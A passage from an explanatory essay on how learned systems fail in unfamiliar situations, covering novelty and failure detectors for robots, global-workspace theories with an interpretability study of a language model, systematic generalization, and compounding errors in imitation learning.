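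Other detectors measure how far a new case's features, the numbers in one of the network's late layers, are from the stored features of earlier cases. Features are a better basis for comparison than pixels, because dimming a lamp changes every pixel but hardly changes the scene. But the network learned its features for the old task, so they may leave out whatever makes the new case different. In the simulated tests in *SAFE*, a detector that compared each moment's distance from past successes with its distance from past failures had a ROC-AUC of 80% on familiar tasks and 67% on unfamiliar ones. A version with a different measure of distance scored 81% and 74%.

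An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same job, and the amount by which they disagree is used to judge whether an input is unfamiliar. Training makes the networks agree on inputs like the training examples but leaves them free to differ on others. They can still all make the same mistake, as the vision networks did when they all mistook a stretcher for a matchstick. Running several large networks at once also takes a lot of computation. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, left ensembles out of their robot tests for this reason and used random network distillation, which needs less computation. This method trains one network, on familiar inputs only, to copy the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. A large difference between the two networks' outputs indicates an unfamiliar input.

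All three kinds of score need a threshold, and conformal prediction can set one with a known false-alarm rate. For example, an engineer can record the highest novelty score in each of 99 successful robot runs and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. If a new successful run comes from the same pool, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it is in the top five, so the false-alarm rate is 5%, however crude the score is.

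In classification, the same method outputs a set of answers. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. A conformal predictor might return "B or D" at 95% confidence, so the doctor knows what to test for next. A higher confidence level tends to produce a larger set, and at 100% the set contains all four diseases.

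The guarantee requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A novel situation breaks this condition. If the patient has a fifth disease, no list drawn from A to D can be right. The robot's guarantee also covers only false alarms during successful runs, so a useless score could satisfy it and miss most failures.

### What familiar examples can't teach a detector

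A detector trained only on familiar inputs relies on assumptions about how unfamiliar ones will differ. For example, a detector trained on photographs of cats and dogs might flag every aeroplane but accept every fox as a dog. The training photographs are the same whether it will later encounter aeroplanes or foxes, so developers can't use them to determine which detector to build. If a novel case looks exactly like a familiar one, as a very clean glass door can look like an open doorway, no detector can distinguish them from the image alone.

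Zhen Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, made such limits precise using the theory of probably approximately correct learning. In this theory, a class of problems is learnable if some method, given enough examples, will very probably come close to the best achievable result on every problem in the class. Fang derived a condition that detection problems must satisfy to be learnable, then proved that in several settings no method can meet this standard. Useful detectors are still possible, because some of the theorems' assumptions may not hold in practice, and Fang also found conditions under which detection is learnable.

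Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, partly because it demands uniform learnability, where one fixed number of examples must be enough for every problem in the class. If harder problems may use more examples, several cases that were unlearnable become learnable. Developers then have a method that works with enough data, but they may not know in advance how much is enough. Under either definition, a detector needs assumptions about what novel inputs look like, just as a classifier needs an assumption that links its training data to the cases in use.

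### When most alarms are false

Even a good novelty detector can produce mostly false alarms if novel situations are rare. Suppose one camera frame in 1,000 shows something novel, and the detector flags 95% of the novel frames and 5% of the ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 frames, it would flag 95 of the 100 novel ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct.

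At 30 frames a second, 100,000 frames last about 55 minutes, so the machine would get roughly three false alarms every two seconds. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1%. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would achieve this if errors were independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Waiting also delays the response in an emergency, as the fatal Uber crash of 2018 showed.

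Researchers usually test detectors where failures are common, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be on a robot that rarely fails. The real-robot tests in *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. If half the runs fail, a detector that catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 24% of successes would be right in 76% of its alarms, but on a robot that fails once in 50 runs, it would be right in only 6%.

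### Failure detectors for robots

Unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of failure for a robot that attempts many kinds of task. According to *SAFE*, vision-language-action models typically succeed in 80% to 90% of runs on tasks from their training and in 30% to 60% on new ones. An alarm that went off for anything new would interrupt the runs on new tasks that would have succeeded. Recent detectors therefore try to predict whether the current run is failing, whatever the cause.

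*SAFE* trains a failure detector, a small network one or two layers deep, on successful and failed runs to output a failure score from the policy's internal features. The features of failing runs clustered in the same region even when the tasks differed, so the detector could work on tasks it had not been trained on. In simulation, its ROC-AUC on such tasks was 78%, compared with 74% for the best distance method, and it added less than a millisecond per step.

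Xu and colleagues wanted to detect failures without training on failed runs, since nobody can collect examples of every way a robot might drop a part. Their best detector learns a transformation that turns observations from successful demonstrations into ordinary random noise. When an observation is unfamiliar, the transformation produces values too large for such noise. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. For the best method in each setting, it averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot.

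Raising the camera by 10 cm partway through a simulated run made these detectors only slightly worse. New starting conditions on the real robot did much more harm. The team gave the robot either a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it or a green towel after training it with white and grey ones. With thresholds set on familiar conditions, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that the successful runs were often slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Thresholds set on successful runs from the new conditions worked better, but developers can collect such runs only once they know the new conditions.

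Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a failure detector for the change. They trained it and set its threshold on data that also included runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions. They scored detectors by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. The table compares their detector with the original one and with a rule that predicts failure every time.

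| F1 score | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Detector from *SAFE* | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Detector from Rajaprakash and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The added runs improved the scores in every column. But on the real robot with π0, both detectors did worse than the rule that ignores the robot. That rule scores well because more than half the runs failed, and it would be useless in practice. The comparison still shows how many failures the detectors missed. The scores are also averages over nine alarm thresholds, some of them poor choices. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their detector could still fail under unexpected kinds of change, and that adding varied runs does not restore the conformal guarantee.

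*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports a much higher figure for a monitor called Sentinel, which detected over 97% of failures of kinds it had not been prepared for. Sentinel looks for erratic behavior and stalling. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the plans keep contradicting each other where they overlap, the robot is behaving erratically. A stalled robot may produce consistent plans, so a separate vision-language model watches the video and judges whether the task is progressing.

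The 97% is the share of failures Sentinel caught, and it doesn't account for false alarms. A monitor that always raised an alarm would catch 100%. The policies Sentinel monitored also each performed a single task. Its check for contradictory plans did less well in other researchers' tests. To save time, *SAFE* gave it ten sampled plans per step instead of the usual 256, and its ROC-AUC on π0's unfamiliar LIBERO tasks was 48%, no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues kept all 256 plans, but the check then took 1.45 seconds per step, and its alarms usually came after a successful run would have finished.

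Labels are another cause of late alarms. Most training data record only whether a whole run failed, so a detector learns to treat the normal movements before a mistake as part of the failure. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. To limit this work, they first trained the detector on easily obtained warning signs, such as contradictory plans, near-motionless arms and wild movements. People then labelled only the runs the detector was least certain about. Ma and colleagues report better detection and timing for three policies.

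Some of these experiments show a fault that better detection can't fix. In two simulated runs in *SAFE*, the gripper missed the object, but the policy went on to the placing movement anyway. The small detector flagged both runs from the policy's own features. Those features already distinguished failure from success, perhaps simply because the camera showed an empty gripper, but they did not make the policy try again.

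### Perlis's proposal to note, assess and guide

Perlis finds that brittle systems lack the ability to handle anomalies, by which he means any mismatch between what a system expects and what it observes. He proposes adding a monitoring program, the metacognitive loop, that runs alongside the main one. The loop holds expectations and notes when an observation violates one. It then assesses what might explain the violation, guides a response into place, and revises its expectations if necessary.

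The responses are meant to be simple. A system can try again, check the observation, ask for help, postpone the task, give up, or start training. Perlis suspects that a small set of anomaly types and responses would be enough for almost every domain. His analogy is a person who is kidnapped and wakes up in Finland. Most people have no plan for this, but they would find a way to make themselves understood and eventually get home.

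His group tested the idea in several programs. The experiment with switched rewards used a grid of 64 squares with rewards in two corners, and the rewards swapped places after 10,000 steps. Ordinary learning programs recovered poorly because they had to undo their earlier learning step by step. Versions with the loop tracked the average reward and the time between rewards. When these measures departed from expectations, the programs could ignore the problem, change the learning rate, or discard what they had learned and start again. These versions recovered faster and more completely than the ordinary programs, and their advantage grew with the size of the change.

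In the tank game Bolo, the program had no plan for gun emplacements that fired back, and one destroyed its tank. It compared its successes with its failures and found that only emplacements with intact armour had destroyed it. It then tried its available actions until it discovered that shooting reduced the armour. A dialogue program handled a misunderstanding similarly. A user asked for "the Boston train", rejected the train the program sent, and asked for the Boston train again. The original program sent the same train again, whereas the version with the loop chose another.

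These tests support the idea in small worlds where the programmers had chosen what to monitor and which responses to offer. The group built a separate loop for each program. In 2010 it was still planning a single loop for all domains, which it intended to try in dialogue, simulated reconnaissance robots and robots on a mock-up of Mars. Perlis concedes that the proposal may only move the difficulty elsewhere, if forming the right expectations or explaining a violation turns out to be as hard as intelligence itself. The robot detectors of 2025 and 2026 don't settle this, since they mostly cover the noting step. Sentinel distinguishes erratic from stalled behaviour, which is a small start on assessment, but it doesn't identify what went wrong.

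### What better detection would fix

A failure detector can prevent damage without making a robot better at its task. If a robot succeeds in 45 of 100 runs on unfamiliar tasks, a detector that catches 76% of failures and wrongly stops 24% of successes would cut the failures that go unstopped from 55 to 13. That is a large gain if the failures involve broken glass or injured people. But the robot would finish only 34 tasks unaided, because the detector would interrupt 11 runs that would have succeeded. With a perfect detector it would finish 45, the same as with no detector.

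To finish more tasks, a robot that detects a new situation also needs a response that works. Stopping is enough when a person can take over, and trying again may work after an unlucky slip. The grid-world learner could discard its old habits because it had thousands of steps to learn new ones. But a policy with fixed weights that reaches for the bottle's old position will probably reach there again on the next attempt, even if the robot detects the problem immediately.

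Better detection would therefore make brittle systems much less dangerous, and would prevent some failures where the system can retry, switch to a backup or get help from a human. It would not prevent failures where the system has no suitable action to fall back on. When π0.5 misses a grocery item that has moved, detecting the change perfectly and stopping would not raise its success rate. Singh and Kanjilal's policy, which was trained on rearranged scenes and used a list of object positions, succeeded far more often without any novelty alarm.

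## Combining existing knowledge in a new way

Sometimes a robot fails even though it already has all the parts of the response it needs. Zhou and colleagues' policy, for example, failed to combine its bowl and stove skills. If brittle systems lack flexible integration, this should be their typical failure. The idea of flexible integration comes from theories about people. Researchers have since built the proposed mechanism into small networks and found something like it inside a large one.

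### A supervisor for habits

Norman and Shallice split the control of human action into two levels. The lower level consists of schemas, which are learned routines such as picking up a cup. Perceiving something triggers the schemas that fit it, some more strongly than others. If two schemas need the same hand, the more strongly triggered one runs, and the person acts without deliberating. The upper level, the supervisory attention system, handles cases where the habitual action would be wrong. It acts only by strengthening some schemas and weakening others, so that a weakly triggered schema can run instead of a habitual one.

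*Executive attention, task selection and attention-based learning* (Garforth, McHale and Meehan, 2006) describes three jobs for the supervisor: noticing that an action departs from the intention, adjusting the strength of the competing schemas, and generating a new plan when adjustment isn't enough. When the supervisor fails in people, habits take over. Some patients reach for a cup in front of them even after agreeing not to. Healthy people have milder lapses, as when the psychologist William James meant to dress for dinner and realised he was dressing for bed. Garforth and colleagues compare these failures to those of robots that, in unfamiliar circumstances, keep switching tasks or persist with one that isn't making progress.

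They built both levels from about 1,000 artificial neurons in a simulated robot that had to carry food home. On the way, the robot began to turn towards other food. The supervisor detected and suppressed this unplanned action, and after two or three seconds of learning the robot ignored the food without supervision. The team then cut one connection at a time. Without the link from the supervisor to the competition between schemas, the robot drove to the new food even though the supervisor had detected the error. With another link cut, it wavered between food and home and took more than eight seconds to learn.

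This robot could protect a plan from distraction, but the researchers supplied the plan. They had not built the part that generates new plans, which a robot needs in a novel situation.

### One cycle of a global workspace

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed how new combinations of knowledge could arise. In his global workspace theory, the mind has many specialized processes that run at the same time, mostly without access to one another's results. It also has a workspace, a limited-capacity store whose contents all these processes can access at once.

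Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure*, give the example of a robot that keeps colliding with people while searching a room. Specialists for tasks such as vision, hearing and route planning each work on their own input, and their results compete for the workspace. If the report of the collisions wins because it matters most to the current goal, every specialist receives it. Most don't use it, but the person detector starts to track the people in the room. In the next cycle the detector's result wins, and the route planner receives the people's positions and plans a way round them, even though nobody connected the two specialists in advance.

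Connecting ten specialists directly to one another takes 90 one-way links, while connecting them through a workspace takes 20, one in and one out for each. Because any specialist can follow any other, the ten can also run in 10,000 different four-step sequences without anyone having to build them individually. Nakanishi and colleagues hypothesize that a fixed pipeline would need a large tree of modules to cover the same sequences, but they report no experiment. The workspace also depends on a common format, since specialists can't use a broadcast they can't interpret.

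*A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006) used such a cycle to let a simulated robot try out actions before performing them. The robot stands among three coloured cylinders, and its camera shows only the one straight ahead. In the paper's example, the robot's reflexes first favour a right turn. A veto blocks the turn while an internal loop predicts that the camera would then show a red cylinder. If the robot associates red with punishment, the tendency to turn right weakens and a left turn becomes the strongest candidate. The loop now predicts a view of a blue cylinder, which the robot associates with reward, so the veto lifts and the robot turns left.

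The robot's predictions are only as good as the associations it has already learned in those surroundings. Shanahan also says that he used the workspace for deliberation, not to assemble a response to a novel situation.

### Coalitions that nobody planned

*The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, a later paper by Shanahan, addresses novel situations. Its main example is a crow called Betty, who had to get a small bucket of food out of a tube with only a straight piece of wire. She bent the wire into a hook. Eight-year-old children typically solve this problem, but four-year-olds consistently fail.

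Betty apparently combined her knowledge of bending things with her knowledge of using tools to reach food. Shanahan finds it more impressive that her brain brought the two together when nothing in the scene indicated that bending was relevant. An animal with 50 possible actions has 125,000 possible three-step plans, too many to go through one by one. Shanahan suggests that groups of brain processes form coalitions, including some that neither evolution nor experience prepared, and that these compete in parallel until one controls the animal's behaviour. For this to work, influence has to converge on a richly connected core of brain regions and spread out again.

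Shanahan concedes that the description sounds somewhat fanciful. The paper is not meant to explain the crow's performance in detail, and a crow that had bent wire for food before would not have needed a new coalition. People's coalitions also fail, as when he once removed the U-bend from under his sink and then emptied its dirty water back down the plughole.

A workspace allows any two pieces of knowledge to be combined, but it doesn't explain why the right two are combined. Shanahan's coalitions are meant to explain this, but he leaves open how the competition between coalitions comes to favour combinations that are both relevant and effective.

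### Systematicity and the commands with "jump"

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar criticism of neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A program that builds sentences from symbols has this property automatically, because the same rule accepts "John" and "the girl" in either place. A network can have it too, but can just as well learn one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks could not explain why human thought is systematic unless they merely implemented a symbol system.

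Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their dataset, SCAN, pairs about 20,000 simple commands with the actions that carry them out, so "walk twice" is paired with two walking steps. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word. When the training commands were drawn at random, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. In another experiment, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, but included the other verbs in longer commands too, such as "walk twice". The networks learned these commands, but got only about 1% of the new commands with "jump" right.

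A child who knows what "twice" means doesn't need to practise it separately with every verb, but the networks did, because their training never penalized a rule for "twice" that worked only with the verbs it had appeared with in training. This is the same kind of failure as a shortcut, except that the networks relied on familiar combinations of words instead of a grass background.

Five years later the same two researchers trained a network that passed. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) used a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, with no added components for handling symbols. They trained it on a long series of small tasks, each with its own made-up vocabulary. In one task, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for doing something three times, and in the next task the words meant something else. The network received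 a few examples and had to interpret a new combination. Memorizing the words didn't help, so training rewarded working out their meanings from the examples and combining them. On a test of this kind, people gave the expected answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. On SCAN commands with "jump", its error rate was below 1%.

The result counters the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to be systematic. An ordinary network that learned to combine its skills just from a change in practice would undermine the integration account, and this one comes close. But the researchers designed the practice to reward combination, and the test called for the kind of combinations the network had practised. When SCAN commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the network got all of them wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also reply that they wanted to know why people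 are systematic as a matter of course, and that a network that becomes systematic under one training scheme but not another doesn't explain this.

### A network that adds by counting

*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) compares a network that has a workspace with ordinary networks. The task is to add two numbers and give the last digit of the sum, which a program can do by repeating one known operation, adding 1. The workspace network has an input module that takes in a digit, an incrementer that adds 1 to whatever is in the workspace, and an output module that gives the answer. At every step a controller, a small recurrent network, assigns the three modules weights that add up to 1, and the workspace receives the weighted sum of their outputs. To add 3 to 2, the controller should put the weight on the input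 module so that 2 enters the workspace, then on the incrementer three times to get 3, 4 and 5, then on the output module.

The controller discovered this sequence from right and wrong answers alone, and the network solved every addition in the test set, including those left out of its training. A harder version, which took handwritten digits as input and learned its own incrementer, was right 90.0% of the time.

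To test whether the controller had learned a procedure, the researchers left some of the numbers to be added out of the training set. For example, a network trained to add the numbers 1 through 7 had to add 9. They compared the workspace network with a purely recurrent network and a transformer, all tuned in the same way. The workspace network had the fewest parameters and did significantly better in every condition except one, in which networks trained on 1 through 7 had to add 8. It also took longer to become confident when the number to be added was larger, as a child counting on fingers does, whereas the other two settled on an answer at the outset.

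The comparison was uneven because the researchers had designed the modules by hand in these tests. The workspace network started with a perfect "add 1" operation, while the other two had to learn addition from examples. The result shows that a controller can learn to reuse a known operation more times than it has before, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the workspace from the benefit of being given the right modules. A better comparison would have been an ordinary network with the same "add 1" module and no shared workspace.

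### Rehearsing a combination before acting

In the addition task, only the number of steps was new. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, the Obelisk team at the Astera Institute (2025) wanted a problem that was new in kind but could still be solved by thought alone, so they left a combination of familiar elements out of training.

In one experiment, an agent lives in a small grid world where zombies chase it and cost it points on contact. "Angels" wander around and kill any zombie they touch, which earns the agent points. A single-use special block can kill one creature or break open one door. In training, the agent met all of these, and some of them in pairs, but never zombies, angels and the special block together. The test put the agent among several zombies with one block and two closed rooms, one holding a cow and the other angels. Killing a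 zombie uses up the block and leaves the agent defenceless against the others. The solution is to break open the angels' door so that the angels can kill the zombies.

Before each real attempt, the agent made three imagined ones, in which it chose actions and a separately trained network called a world model predicted the results. The agent kept its memory from one attempt to the next. To make rehearsal worthwhile, the team regularly generated new training tasks and kept the 10% in which the agent's score improved most between the first imagined attempt and the real one.

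In its first imagined attempt at the test problem, the agent rarely opened the angels' door. In later imagined attempts it settled on opening that door, and it carried this over to its single real attempt. Its average score still fell well below the possible maximum, mainly because of weaknesses in the world model. When the team let the agent rehearse in the real simulator, where every prediction is correct, it opened the right door more often, in about 85% of runs.

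The team also tested whether the agent was using what it had imagined. They changed the reward it received when an angel killed a zombie during rehearsal in the real simulator.

| Imagined reward when an angel kills a zombie | Share of real attempts with the angels' door opened |
|---|---|
| 2 (the normal value) | 86% |
| 0 | 61% |
| −4 | 25% |

Rehearsal therefore affects the choice. The 61% is weaker evidence against this than it might seem, because freeing the angels still removes the danger from the zombies even when the kills earn nothing. The 25% is harder to explain, and suggests that the agent was somewhat inclined to open that door whatever it imagined.

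Zhou and colleagues' robot would also need to foresee what two familiar skills would achieve together. But the agent's designers fixed how many times it rehearsed and for how long, and its world is a grid of 81 squares with a few kinds of object. They compared the agent after rehearsal with the same agent before rehearsal, not with a differently trained agent that never rehearses. Like the addition network, the agent is evidence that machinery for combining knowledge can work when the parts are reliable, but a robot predicts what its gripper will do to a bowl much less reliably than a simulator predicts what zombies will do.

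### Workspace-like representations in a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that training produces something like a global workspace in language models, although nobody builds one into commercial models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) starts from a person's ability to report something, which psychologists use to decide whether the person has conscious access to it.

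A language model turns each token, a word or a piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. The last layer's list determines which token comes next. The researchers asked how a small change to the list h at an intermediate layer would change the final lists, at the same position t or any later one t′. They averaged the answer over positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t.

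J is a table of numbers that converts the intermediate list, h, into the terms of the last layer. Applying the model's usual output step to J·h gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the list makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging across contexts matters because a feature could push the model towards a word in one odd context without representing that word in general. Each token corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. J-space is the researchers' name for the lists that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity.

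This method is designed to find concepts the model is disposed to say. To test whether the model also reasons with them, the researchers swapped one concept for another. Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears among the top tokens in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

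A workspace should also make the same content available to many different processes. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space and asked for the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the method may fail to find them there.

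The experiment most directly relevant to Norman and Shallice's distinction used passages that never name the language they are written in. For a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
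| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages partway | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" was present in the J-space in all four tasks, but the model used it in only the first two. The model evidently has another representation of the language that keeps its writing in Spanish. Similarly, the model tracks the length of a line of text to determine where to break it, but the number enters the J-space only when a question requires it.

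The researchers then removed the J-space's contents by setting the model's activity along the ten most active directions at each token to zero, except those for tokens it was about to say. Across fourteen tasks, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, find an answer in a passage, judge whether a review was positive, and tell whether a sentence was grammatical. It became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher, and recalling answers to trivia questions. The heaviest removal brought accuracy close to zero on questions with an unspoken middle step. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps contained the intermediate results.

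These results fit the theory well, but the tasks that suffered and the tasks that didn't are not exactly the new and the routine ones. The removal hurt trivia recall, which doesn't require combining anything, but spared exam questions, some of which must require several facts at once. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that one could define a task as automatic for the model if it survives the removal, but then the finding that removal spares automatic tasks would be true whatever the experiment showed. The swaps are better evidence because the researchers changed one concept and could predict the new answer.

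### Dehaene and Naccache's reservations

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed the brain version of Baars's theory, discussed the work with Anthropic's team while it was in progress, so they are well informed but not independent judges of it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark and think brains and machines may both arrive at a workspace when they have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results. They also list differences.

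In people, entry into the workspace is all or nothing. A faint image either triggers a sudden, widespread and lasting burst of brain activity or fades unnoticed. The first draft of the Anthropic study had not shown this in the model. Later tests used artificial blends of two country names. The model's early layers represented the two countries in proportion to the blend, but its middle layers settled on one of them. Dehaene and Naccache still think sudden entry has not been fully demonstrated in the model.

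The J-space also differs in capacity, with about 25 directions active at once, while human working memory holds three or four items. However, many of the 25 are near-synonyms, and a later analysis found about six distinct ideas, one or two per layer. If the workspace is a bottleneck, holding one thing in mind should interfere with doing another. Holding a concept in mind did interfere with the model's arithmetic, but only moderately.

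The brain's workspace probably has its own cells with long connections, and signals circulate in it. The J-space shares its units with everything else in the model, and information passes through the layers once per token. Having many layers may partly make up for this, since the model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by producing 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. Each new token also starts another pass that can draw on the earlier ones. But the number of layers limits the number of steps within one pass, while a person can keep thinking about a problem for an hour, or look at an overturned chair until it makes sense.

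In one test of habit, the model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France without naming it. The model then had to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name France when asked to, but it failed to avoid naming it about five times as often. The early J-space seems to help hold back strongly triggered responses, a job that Norman and Shallice gave to the supervisor.

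The findings above concern what the model can do with information, and brittleness depends only on that. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, and they expect the impression that consciousness involves anything more to fade as the mechanism becomes clear. Someone who rejects their view can still accept every experiment above. Removing the J-space also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, but it did the same to its descriptions of a stranger opening a letter, so this is evidence about the model's writing, not its feelings.

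### Familiar problems with a change in them

Language models have often failed when a familiar problem comes with an unfamiliar condition. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on ordinary tasks with altered rules. The model was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but much worse in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13, even though it could explain what base 9 was. Addition in the two bases differs only in when to carry, so GPT-4 seems to have learned much of its addition as a habit tied to base 10.

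*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, added irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems. In the best-known example, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of those from the last day are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. The added clauses lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points in one small model and by about 17 in o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) tested models on medical questions that resemble textbook cases but include details that make the textbook answer wrong. Leading models of the time, including o1, did worse than physicians.

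GPT-4 is more than three years old and o1-preview is two. OpenAI has replaced both several times, so the size of these drops doesn't measure how current models perform. The errors still matter to the argument because they closely resemble dressing for bed instead of dinner. The model has the skill and the question contains the relevant information, but the model answers out of habit.

If a model has a workspace and still makes such an error, missing machinery can't explain its lack of flexible integration. Researchers then have to identify the step that failed, and the Anthropic experiments suggest several possibilities. The altered condition may never enter the workspace, just as the length of a line stays out until someone asks for it. The condition may enter, but the model may reach its answer by another route, as when it continued in Spanish with "French" in its J-space. Or the workspace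 may be holding too much other content. Each of these would be a real failure of integration, and researchers could tell them apart by reading the J-space while the model works on the kiwi problem, then inserting or removing the offending clause.

A less welcome possibility for the theory is that the condition "base 9" enters the workspace and reaches every process that could use it, but none of them can carry at nine. The combination then fails because a component is missing, and the remedy is practice with other bases, as the training-data account would predict. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's network never had this problem because its designers supplied a perfect incrementer.

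The integration account is therefore plausible only where a system demonstrably has each piece of knowledge it needs, has the information about what is different, and still follows its habit. This is narrower than the usual version of the account. Networks do not need a dedicated architecture to combine what they know. Lake and Baroni's transformer learned to do so from suitable practice, and Claude's J-space arose without anyone designing it and without the kind of evolution that shaped brains.

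It is hard to show that a robot meets these conditions. Suppose the policy with the bowl and the stove receives its two instructions one after the other. If it now succeeds, the problem was combining the two skills. If it puts the bowl down and then misses the knob, the cause may simply be that the arm is now beside the bowl, and no demonstration of turning the knob started from there.

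## Robot errors that grow in unfamiliar states

Unlike a classifier's answer, a robot's movement changes its next input, so even a small mistake can turn a familiar situation into a novel one halfway through a task. A correct movement can also do this, such as when an arm puts down a bowl and ends up in an unfamiliar state.

### How one mistake leads to the next

A classifier that gets 1% of photographs wrong makes, on average, one mistake in 100 photographs. Now take a robot that has learned a 100-step task from demonstrations and has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the path that the demonstrations covered. If no demonstration showed the way back, it stays off the path. The chance that it is off course at step t is

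1 − 0.99^t,

which is 10% at step 10, 39% at step 50 and 63% at step 100. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of steps off course:

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 37.2.

The robot therefore spends about 37 of its 100 steps off course. If it made the same mistakes but always returned to the path immediately, it would spend about one step off course, which matches the classifier's error rate.

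Without recovery, error grows faster than the length of the task. The same robot would spend 0.5 steps off course in a 10-step task and 2.0 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the error. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general limit of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each wrong step carries a penalty of at most 1. Over T steps, the policy's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². The limit grows with T² because a longer task has more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more later steps that it can affect.

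That limit describes the worst case, and many tasks tolerate small errors. A robot wiping a table can drift by a centimetre and still clean it. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the robot can recover. In the example, halving the chance of leaving the path, from 1% to 0.5% per step, reduces the time off course from 37 steps to 22. Leaving that chance at 1% but giving the robot a 10% chance per step of returning to the path reduces the time to 8 steps. Developers may therefore gain more by training the robot on a few examples of recovery than by making it imitate perfect runs more closely.

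Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell used this idea in a 2011 training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers train a policy on ordinary demonstrations, then let it control the robot and record the states it reaches. An expert gives the correct action for each of those states. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. The data soon include the states that the policy's mistakes lead to. If the expert can recover from a mistake with limited further error, the total error grows in proportion to T instead of T².

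The three researchers tried this in a kart-racing game. A policy trained only on the expert's driving kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy stopped falling off. The method is expensive on a real robot because an imperfect policy has to make mistakes with real objects while an expert labels the mistakes. It also can't help with irreversible mistakes, such as dropping a glass, though a failure detector might stop the robot before it lets go.

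### Earlier failures outside the laboratory

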